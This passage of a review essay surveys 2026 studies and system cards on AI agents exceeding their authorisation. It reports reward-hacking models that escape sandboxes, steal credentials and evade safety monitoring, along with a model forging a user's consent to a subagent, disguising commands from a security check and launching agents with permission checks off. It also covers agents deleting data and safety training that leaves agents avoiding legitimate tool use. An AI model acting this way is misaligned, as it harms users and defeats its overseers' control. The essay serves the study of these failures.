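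Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a cleaner replication with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and running each condition five times. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated. Training on a patched version of the problems, where the cheats didn't work, did not make the model more misaligned. The misalignment in their experiment thus came from rewarded cheating, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks was not enough to cause it.

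They also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher than without the documents (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A developer who had only interviewed the model would have expected lower scores.

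Other teams have found that cheating spread less to other misconduct, or have struggled to produce cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no egregious misalignment after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a large set of coding environments where cheating was possible. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect this was because they used Qwen 3 models, which tended not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily when fine-tuned on examples.

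A small amount of bad data may be enough to teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that if 1% of the examples a model imitates contain cheating, the cheating reappears during later reinforcement learning, which strengthens it and spreads it to other domains. A filter that keeps every successful trajectory would let such examples through.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be open to cheating. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in their simulated security tests. Afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also tried to evade safety monitoring so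 that it could cheat on a task.

When there was no clear grader to satisfy, the same model appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of the research sabotage that the 2025 study had reported. OpenAI calls this pattern *reward-seeking*, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A safety test without an obvious score could easily miss it. The experiment is the best evidence so far that the effect occurs in frontier-scale models, but the trained version had also had much more reinforcement learning than the original. Comparing it with a copy trained for as long on patched environments would separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training.

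### Equal ability, different conduct

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, comes closer to holding ability constant. Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and built tasks that it could complete within the rules but that gave a higher reward for breaking them. In one task, the agent works through a list of jobs using its own computation and calls to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but calls beyond the limit get more real work done. The reward therefore measures the work accurately, but not whether the agent was authorized to do it.

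Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward alone and another on the same reward minus 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point. The table compares both copies with the untrained model over 48 attempts under each limit. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Real work under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
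| Real work under a wider limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Attempts that used the wider limit lawfully | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The two trained copies were almost equally capable when the limit was wide, but one broke the tight limit nine times as often as the penalised copy because its reward took no account of authority. The penalised copy was also more capable and better behaved than the untrained model, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more violations. Training a model to act doesn't have to either, since both copies finished the basic task in every attempt.

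To settle the question about the default, an experiment would need to vary the penalty for stopping to ask, but Shen varied the penalty for breaking a rule. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the tasks are artificial. Each condition used only one trained copy, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. Shen notes that nobody has tested whether the effect grows with model size.

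Shen also varied how often the rules and the reward conflicted. When they conflicted in a quarter of the training tasks, the agent made profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% when they always conflicted. But the lower rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates, so making conflicts less frequent had only delayed the violations. A developer tracking completed work would have seen steady improvement throughout.

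In principle, the penalty works when λ is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. If the best attempt that follows the rule earns 0.7 and the best that breaks it earns 0.9, any λ above 0.2 gives the rule-following attempt the higher score. Shen's software records every call, so it catches every violation. If it caught only a fraction d, the average penalty would fall to dλ, and in this example a λ of 1 would stop working once detection dropped below 20%. Outside a purpose-built environment, detecting violations is likely to be harder than choosing λ.

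### Training for scope and whether it carries over

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained the same Qwen model to use no more authority than a task needs. Their software rates every action from 0 to 1 on six scales, including changes to data, access to secrets and breadth of effect. For each scale it takes the highest value reached during the run, z, and compares it with the level judged sufficient for the task, z_req. The excess is:

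max(z − z_req, 0)

The reward falls as the excess grows. For example, an agent asked only to suggest a patch for a bug may read the report freely, but any write lowers its reward.

After 1,500 training tasks, the model used excess authority in 0.79% of 2,896 test runs, down from 4.56%. The share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, but most of that gain came from completing more tasks, since excess authority was already rare. The model also succeeded safely in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task it had not trained on. But Tu and Tu chose this model from three training runs using a subset of the test tasks, and the other two reached only about 86% on that subset.

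The restraint carried over less well to ToolPrivBench, a test built by other researchers that measures how often an agent uses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, for instance after a temporary failure. The untrained model did so in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%. With an instruction to respect privileges, the rates fell to 41.2% and 37.9%, so training had made the model somewhat more responsive to the instruction. A further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark, lowered the rate without the instruction to 38.1%. The model seems to have learned restraint in situations resembling its training more than a general habit of restraint.

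Shen reports wider transfer. After training the agent with the penalty on resource limits, Shen tested it on 32 new release tasks in which the owner changed the approval rules partway through. It finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the copy trained on task reward alone, and both completed all the real work. This is encouraging because keeping to a call limit has little in common with noticing that an approval has expired. But Shen designed both sets of tasks, and they may share cues that an outside benchmark would lack.

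Restraint may also extend to what an agent lets other agents do. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives a single case, chosen as an illustration, in which a helper was analysing two satellite images. The untrained model gave the helper access to the whole image folder and three tools. The trained model gave it the two images, their metadata file and one tool.

Training for good conduct need not use agent tasks. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 wrote dilemmas based on a written specification of good conduct, answered them and graded its own answers. The training used only single chat exchanges, yet the model's score for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, with no loss on harmless ones. In scenarios where an email agent facing replacement could resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die,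 its rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Because these scenarios involve flagrant misconduct, the result is weaker evidence about lesser wrongs, such as deleting a colleague's branch.

Safety training can also make an agent safer by making it less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one method cut a small Qwen model's score on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to avoid calling tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a milder trade-off in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tests used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that could go wrong, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. Across all the training recipes, safer models were less helpful. Training for both aims at once didn't remove the trade-off,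 although the data included runs in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options, and these usually scored well on both.

Plaut had meant to test whether helpfulness training destroys the safety training that developers had already given their models, but there was little to destroy. All 19 open-weight models in the study tended to act at the first opportunity without checking what the right action was. Plaut therefore trained the four models for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards, and measured how much of the gain survived:

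(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

The answer was 84%. Restraint can evidently survive later training that works against it, at least in small models. But Plaut's helpfulness stage taught the models to prefer some recorded runs over others. They had no chance to discover for themselves that violations could earn reward, as Shen's agents did. Restraint might wear away faster under training like Shen's.

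## Experiments on whether agents keep to what they were authorised to do

The experiments by Shen and by Tu and Tu used small models trained for the purpose. In 2026, other research groups gave widely used agents harmless requests and recorded what the agents did beyond what was asked. Zhang and colleagues, who described Emily's inbox, built their test, AuthorizationBench, specifically around authorisation.

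### The authorisation contract

Each task in AuthorizationBench has an authorisation contract with three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

*I* is the user's instruction in ordinary language, *C* is a list of completion criteria, and *O* is a list of actions the user did not authorise. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*, and it is out of authorisation if the agent performs any action in *O*. The two judgements are independent.

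In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum, but does not authorise it to post from the user's account. In the recorded run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. The fix satisfies *C*, so the run was complete and would have passed a test of coding ability, but it was also out of authorisation because the reply matches *O*.

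Zhang and colleagues started from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, which they found in forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They distinguish 14 such pressures, or *triggers*. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague scope or an old instruction that no longer applies. Nine come from elsewhere, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a person without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. Only two of the 14, a planted command and a forged approval, are malicious.

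The sandbox doesn't block the actions in *O*, because the experiment tests whether the agent keeps to what it was authorised to do, not what the system lets it do. The agent can always finish the task without those actions. Each run continues after the task is complete, since the agent may exceed its authorisation while tidying up. Another language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It accepts proposals within the authorised scope and refuses anything in *O*, but never states the limits of that scope unprompted.

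### How often agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses: OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source OpenHands. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 trajectories, and agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate (10.5%) and GLM 5.3 the highest (26.6%), both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

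| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Overstepped under malicious injection | Overstepped under benign pressure | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
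| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 23.5% | 31.8% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to overstepping overall, because opposite changes in two models offset each other. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and both changes were statistically significant. More reasoning gives a model more chance to notice a boundary, but also to find a way past it.

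Agents overstepped at similar average rates in the three harnesses, from 18.1% to 19.7% of runs. The choice of harness still mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Agents exceeded their authorisation about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they didn't (19.7%). In one unfinished run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was looking for a sales target in its workspace. It also searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

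Zhang and colleagues compared malicious and ordinary pressures using 87 pairs of tasks, identical except that one had a malicious trigger and the other an ordinary one. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), and this held for all four models. This may be because developers train models to resist prompt injection. But the result also depends on how persuasive each trigger was, and a forged approval may be easier to spot than a convenient shortcut. The paper reports no rates for individual triggers, so it isn't clear which ordinary pressures caused the most overstepping.

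On 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluation that counted only harmful actions would have missed over a third of all oversteps.

### What the 19.2% can support

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in the test is based on a case in which an agent overstepped, and includes a pressure to do so again. Agents presumably overstep less often on everyday requests. On the other hand, the test counts only the actions listed in *O*, so it misses any overstep that nobody anticipated, and its limits of five minutes and 35 turns exclude long tasks.

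Oversteps also occur less evenly than the average suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration, and found at least one overstep in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and agent. If every run had an independent 19% chance of an overstep, the figure would be about 47%. Particular agents evidently tend to overstep repeatedly on particular tasks, which makes their weaknesses easier to find by testing.

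Claude Opus 5.5 judged the trajectories, with help from software that detected changes to files. A person who labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, an agent asked to send performance dates to a booking agent also included the venue, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this exceeded the request, while Opus 5.5 treated the additions as context. Errors at this rate can't account for the overall result, though they could matter when two configurations differ by a point or two.

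Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task, their odds of overstepping were still 40% lower. This doesn't establish that asking kept them in scope, because a task with an obvious boundary might prompt an agent both to ask and to stay within it.

The timing of the questions complicates the comparison further. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, the agent asked only after it had first overstepped. In the other 99 it asked beforehand and overstepped anyway, while in another 1,935 runs it asked and never overstepped. So only about 5% of agents that asked in time went on to overstep. But this figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that never oversteps has the whole run in which to ask, and one that oversteps early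 has little time to ask first. An experiment that randomly required some agents to ask before consequential steps would settle whether asking prevents oversteps. It would also need real users, who may approve a request that the simulated user always refuses.

### Guessing when the instruction is vague

The request to "clean up old branches" was risky because it didn't identify the branches. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such unclear instructions, using 69 tasks in software operations, including the deletion of stale branches. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The agents ran without permission prompts. To determine whether an agent had overstepped, software compared the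 system before and after each run, without using an AI judge.

Across five combinations of model and harness, agents touched the wrong target or exceeded the intended scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the instruction identified the target uniquely, compared with 8.6% if it gave the vaguest description.

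How much damage a mistake could do had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread, even though asking is more worthwhile when the possible loss is larger.

Agents varied widely in how often they asked the user a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in the open-source OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, since they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant.

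Newer models also ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when only judging what to do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose between acting, asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. The models then had to carry out 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, using tools that included a way to ask the user. All ten asked less often in the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

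The settings differ in more than one way, because a model that acts for itself may choose a milder action than the one it was shown. Still, a safety test based only on what a model says it would do probably overstates how often the model checks with the user.

Pochampally also compared the models' judgements with the majority view of three computer-science students. Each model chose to act in between 20% and 59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have held back, and held back in between 19% and 29% of those where most would have gone ahead. The students agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion about what a request covers.

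### Harm in ordinary tasks

Vague instructions can also lead an agent to do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and an old file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four deleted the credentials. The full benchmark has 500 harmless tasks and uses fixed rules to determine whether an agent overstepped.

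The harness made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. AuthorizationBench, however, found almost no gap between OpenHands and Anthropic's harness. The two tests used different versions, tools and models, and Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out. So a harness that looks safe in one benchmark may not be safe in another. In a check of 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

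*SNARE* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. In one of these, a database migration, all four of the tested agents exposed production credentials. The figure is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% only by coincidence, because *SNARE* adapted its scenarios to bring out this behaviour. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) also searched for failures, by making small changes to ordinary tasks for agents that operate a computer. One agent needlessly changed the security settings for remote login.

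In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to normal use. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a model play the user and the tools from there. Across 900 continuations, the three agents averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale of overreach from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest score.

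In some situations, agents exceeded their authorisation much more often than average. When the user asked questions without requesting any changes, GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Some of the edits affected only comments or documentation. Kimi K3's rate fits Moonshot's own warning about the model's "excessive proactiveness".

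### Stating the limit

Three of these research groups tested the same situation with and without an explicit limit. One of them, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks in *AM-Bench*, leaving out or blurring the goal, context or constraints.

| Experiment | What the instruction stated or left out | Violations when stated | Violations when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
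| Qu and colleagues, three models in Claude Code | What the user consents to | 0–4% | 16–21% |
| Huang and colleagues, average of 20 combinations | The task's constraints | 1% | 95% |
| Lim and Neo, three models | A rule against changing protected files | 0%, 0% and 13% | 87–94% |

Pochampally similarly found that the three models given a written policy on when to ask applied it with 97% to 100% accuracy. Agents can evidently follow written limits, though they often fail to infer limits on their own.

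Qu and colleagues measured the effect on 76 hand-picked scenarios, and for one model it shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 when they also varied other features of the tasks. The agents in AM-Bench broke rules they hadn't been told about, so the 95% figure measures wrong guesses about the rules rather than disobedience. The exception is Kimi K3, which sometimes changed protected files after acknowledging the rule against doing so.

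Completion in AM-Bench was 77.0% with full instructions and 77.5% without the constraints, so a user who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of asking questions by replacing each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result under full instructions. Estimated compliance rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%, which implies that agents asked in at most about a tenth of these runs. An agent can't easily ask about a restriction it has no sign of. A missing goal is easier to notice, and when the goal was missing, the same method raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

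### What questions recover and what they cost

When agents do ask about missing information, the answers can help a great deal. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew them. On one set of tasks, chosen because Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of them within three attempts, removing two details cut its success rate to 38.7%, and adding the question tool brought it back up to 80.6%.

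Asking the user more questions doesn't reliably make agents more successful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), asking a moderate number of questions raised average success from about 15% to over 21%, but further questions were counterproductive, apparently because redundant exchanges distracted the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that as agents asked more questions, their success on programming tasks levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, far more often than Claude, but succeeded in 3% of them, compared with 11% for Claude. The two models differ in other ways, but asking more often didn't make up for those differences.

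Each question also costs the user time and attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put a number on this for customer-service agents:

cost = Σ (1 + e + w)

The sum includes every question the agent asks. Reading effort *e* and avoidability *w* each range from 0 to 1, so a question adds between 1 and 3 to the total. Suppose two questions are equally easy to read, with *e* at 0.2. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is almost entirely avoidable, so *w* might be 0.9 and the question would add 2.1. Asking which replacement they would like is much harder to avoid, so *w* might be 0.1 and the question would add 1.3. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their view of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

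Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. A limit of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward, which measured whether the agent completed the task correctly. The limit didn't apply to confirmations that the company's policy required, so the reduction came mainly from fewer questions about preferences and details. Limiting requests for permission could do more harm, because their main benefit is to prevent oversteps, which can occur even when the agent completes the task.

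## Developers' own tests before release

Developers also test whether their models take actions nobody requested, and publish results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model's release. They can run an unreleased model with its safeguards off, read the reasoning it writes before acting, and search records of how their own employees used it. Few outside researchers can do any of this. But developers choose the tests and decide which results to publish.

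When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model could lock a user out of a system or email journalists and the police. This happened in staged scenarios where the user was doing something seriously wrong and the model's instructions told it to take initiative.

Two months later, OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent, which browsed the web and could make purchases, asked the user before acting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for payments and changes to document access, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI believed the overall figure understated the true rate because the scoring had wrongly counted many cases as failures. The measure did not penalize needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

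### Claude models that go too far to finish a task

By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a model had sometimes taken reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In one case from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an early version leaked information while carrying out a sandbox escape that a simulated user had requested. In rare cases, early versions also seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic observed all the severe incidents in versions that predated some of its most effective training measures. Even these versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6. Evidently, a more capable model can overstep less often and still cause more serious incidents.

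Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, followed in June. Anthropic found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which would make them overeager actions rather than honest mistakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes an automated audit in which the model acts in many simulated situations. The model ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did, and tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Claude Opus 5. But it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

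Anthropic also searched its internal traffic, which includes employees' work and test runs. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Fable 5.1 worked around a safety check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In one case, a user had told it to "post" a code review. A subagent, a second agent that Fable 5.1 had started, refused because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message in the user's name. The message falsely claimed that the user had written the review, and added that the user didn't want to be asked again. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the command.

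In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion that would free computing power an experiment needed. Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. A permission check that relies on the agent's account of what the user said can therefore fail even when it works as designed.

Anthropic found other workarounds that did not involve invented consent. When a faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, the model rewrote a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Even more rarely, in under 0.001% of completions, it wrote scripts to launch other agents with permission checks turned off. In all of these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

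Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers install code. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

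### Guessing passwords at a login screen

Anthropic traced one kind of overstep in Fable 5.1 to its training. A small fraction of the computer-use training environments opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. In some attempts the model succeeded by guessing common credentials, and in a few it created new access keys to get past the screen. The outcome reward reinforced both behaviors.

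Anthropic then built a test from environments that didn't have this flaw in training. The model again met a login screen but had no password. Every Claude model tested tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the environment more seriously in about 20% of its runs. On a separate set of unfamiliar computer-use tasks, it used forbidden shortcuts, such as searching for answer files, about 15% of the time.

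An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such shortcuts or left them available. Anthropic had tested the environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts, and it hadn't rechecked the oldest environments after improving its methods. Fable 5.1 had already trained on the affected environments, which Anthropic has removed from future training until it can fix them.

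This is close to a real-world version of the administrator's password example, in which a reward for finishing the task reinforced an unauthorised way of doing it. It also supports the experimental finding that such habits spread to new settings. Anthropic didn't train a copy of the model without the faulty environments, so the test can't show how much of the guessing those environments caused, and older Claude models guessed just as often.

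### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI built a larger set of scope tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three tests of whether a model respects a restriction.

One test begins just after Auto-review, the second model that checks commands in Codex, has refused a request. The agent may stop or find a safer method, but it fails if it retries something similar or exploits a badly configured reviewer. Another test begins after a warning in the environment, such as an "access denied" error. Most of the situations in that test are low-stakes.

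The third test uses ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model attacks a vulnerable program to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI selected the hardest problems and placed a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that wasn't an authorised target. Breaking into that system was much easier than solving the problem. OpenAI designed this honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

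| Test, at maximum reasoning effort | Sol failed | Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| The environment had given a warning | 64% | 19% |
| An unauthorised system held the flag | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Sol's rate on the honeypot test as 48%. OpenAI doesn't explain why Sol's rate differs between the two documents, but the cause may be the level of reasoning effort or the version of the test. Astra's rate is zero in both. It solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately and failed the rest without attacking the second system.

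Astra's 19% on the warnings test matters as much as its two zeros. Auto-review's refusals include an instruction not to try anything similar, but after an "access denied" message the model has to work out whether a rule or a fault blocked it. Astra seems to obey explicit refusals almost perfectly and implied ones less reliably. Agents showed the same pattern in outside researchers' experiments with stated and unstated limits.

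OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complex, though every task could be completed safely. In half the setups, the model received instructions on when to get the user's approval. Users get this confirmation policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
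|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol made unauthorised transactions more than five times as often as Astra without the policy, and 1.7 times as often with it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, almost matched Astra at 4.6%. The written instructions prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions without retraining. Astra gained less from them, presumably because its training had already taught it much of the policy. Such training matters most to outside developers, who may connect to the model without supplying a policy of this kind.

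ChatGPT agent's 100% for confirming payments in 2025 came from a test of whether it asked when confirmation was clearly due. OpenAI designed the new tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't mean that models have become worse at confirming payments since then.

OpenAI also tested whether agents would engage with other agents unrelated to their task. It gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

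### Simulated work inside OpenAI

All of these tests tempted the model to misbehave. To estimate how often Astra would overstep in normal work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models in Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each generate a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using a reconstructed workspace where it could run code. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

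Sol received 73 flags at level 3 (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Neither received any at level 4. If the two models had the same rate and the flags were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one comparison in a thousand. Minor flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

Some of Astra's serious flags were for overreach. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. When asked to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, it rewrote the safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch. When another user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for individual actions. Astra also received more flags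 than Sol for searching for credentials.

The second case is less clear than the others. The user had explicitly asked for a direct deployment from that branch, so the request arguably covered the steps needed to do it. OpenAI counted it as an overstep because the user hadn't agreed to change the safeguard. Other judges could decide differently, and with only 34 flags, a few such decisions would noticeably change the total.

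Each model in the simulation produced only the last turn, so OpenAI also couldn't observe oversteps that build up over a long session, for example when an agent gradually loses track of a restriction.

### Zero failures and rare failures

The honeypot test and the simulated work estimate different quantities. A model's overall rate of overstepping is the sum, over every situation *s* it may meet, of how common the situation is multiplied by how often the model oversteps in it:

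overall rate = Σ P(s) × P(overstep | s)

The honeypot test estimates P(overstep | s) for one unusual situation. The simulated work estimates the whole sum for one company's coding tasks.

If one task in 10,000 resembled the honeypot test, and a model attacked the unauthorised system in 48% of such tasks, these attacks would occur in 0.0048% of all tasks. Eliminating them would lower an overall rate of 0.135% by less than a twentieth, even though the test result would fall from 48% to zero. The improvement could still matter a great deal, since one successful break-in may do more harm than hundreds of minor oversteps.

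Anthropic's figures on credentials show how widely such rates can vary for a single model. Mythos 5.1 tried to get past the login screen in 100% of runs where it had no password. A classifier flagged clear misuse of credentials, including attempts, in 0.43% of episodes across all the model's training environments, and in none across a fixed set of older environments. The classifier probably uses a narrower definition than the login test, but most of the gap must exist because few tasks give the model a reason to look for a password.

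How much a result of zero failures shows also depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so after 300 clean runs a tester can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%. A model that oversteps in 0.063% of ordinary tasks would complete 300 of them without a serious flag about 83% of the time, and a model with Sol's rate about 67% of the time. Testers would need tens of thousands of ordinary tasks to tell the two rates apart reliably, which is a good reason to use provocative tests as well.

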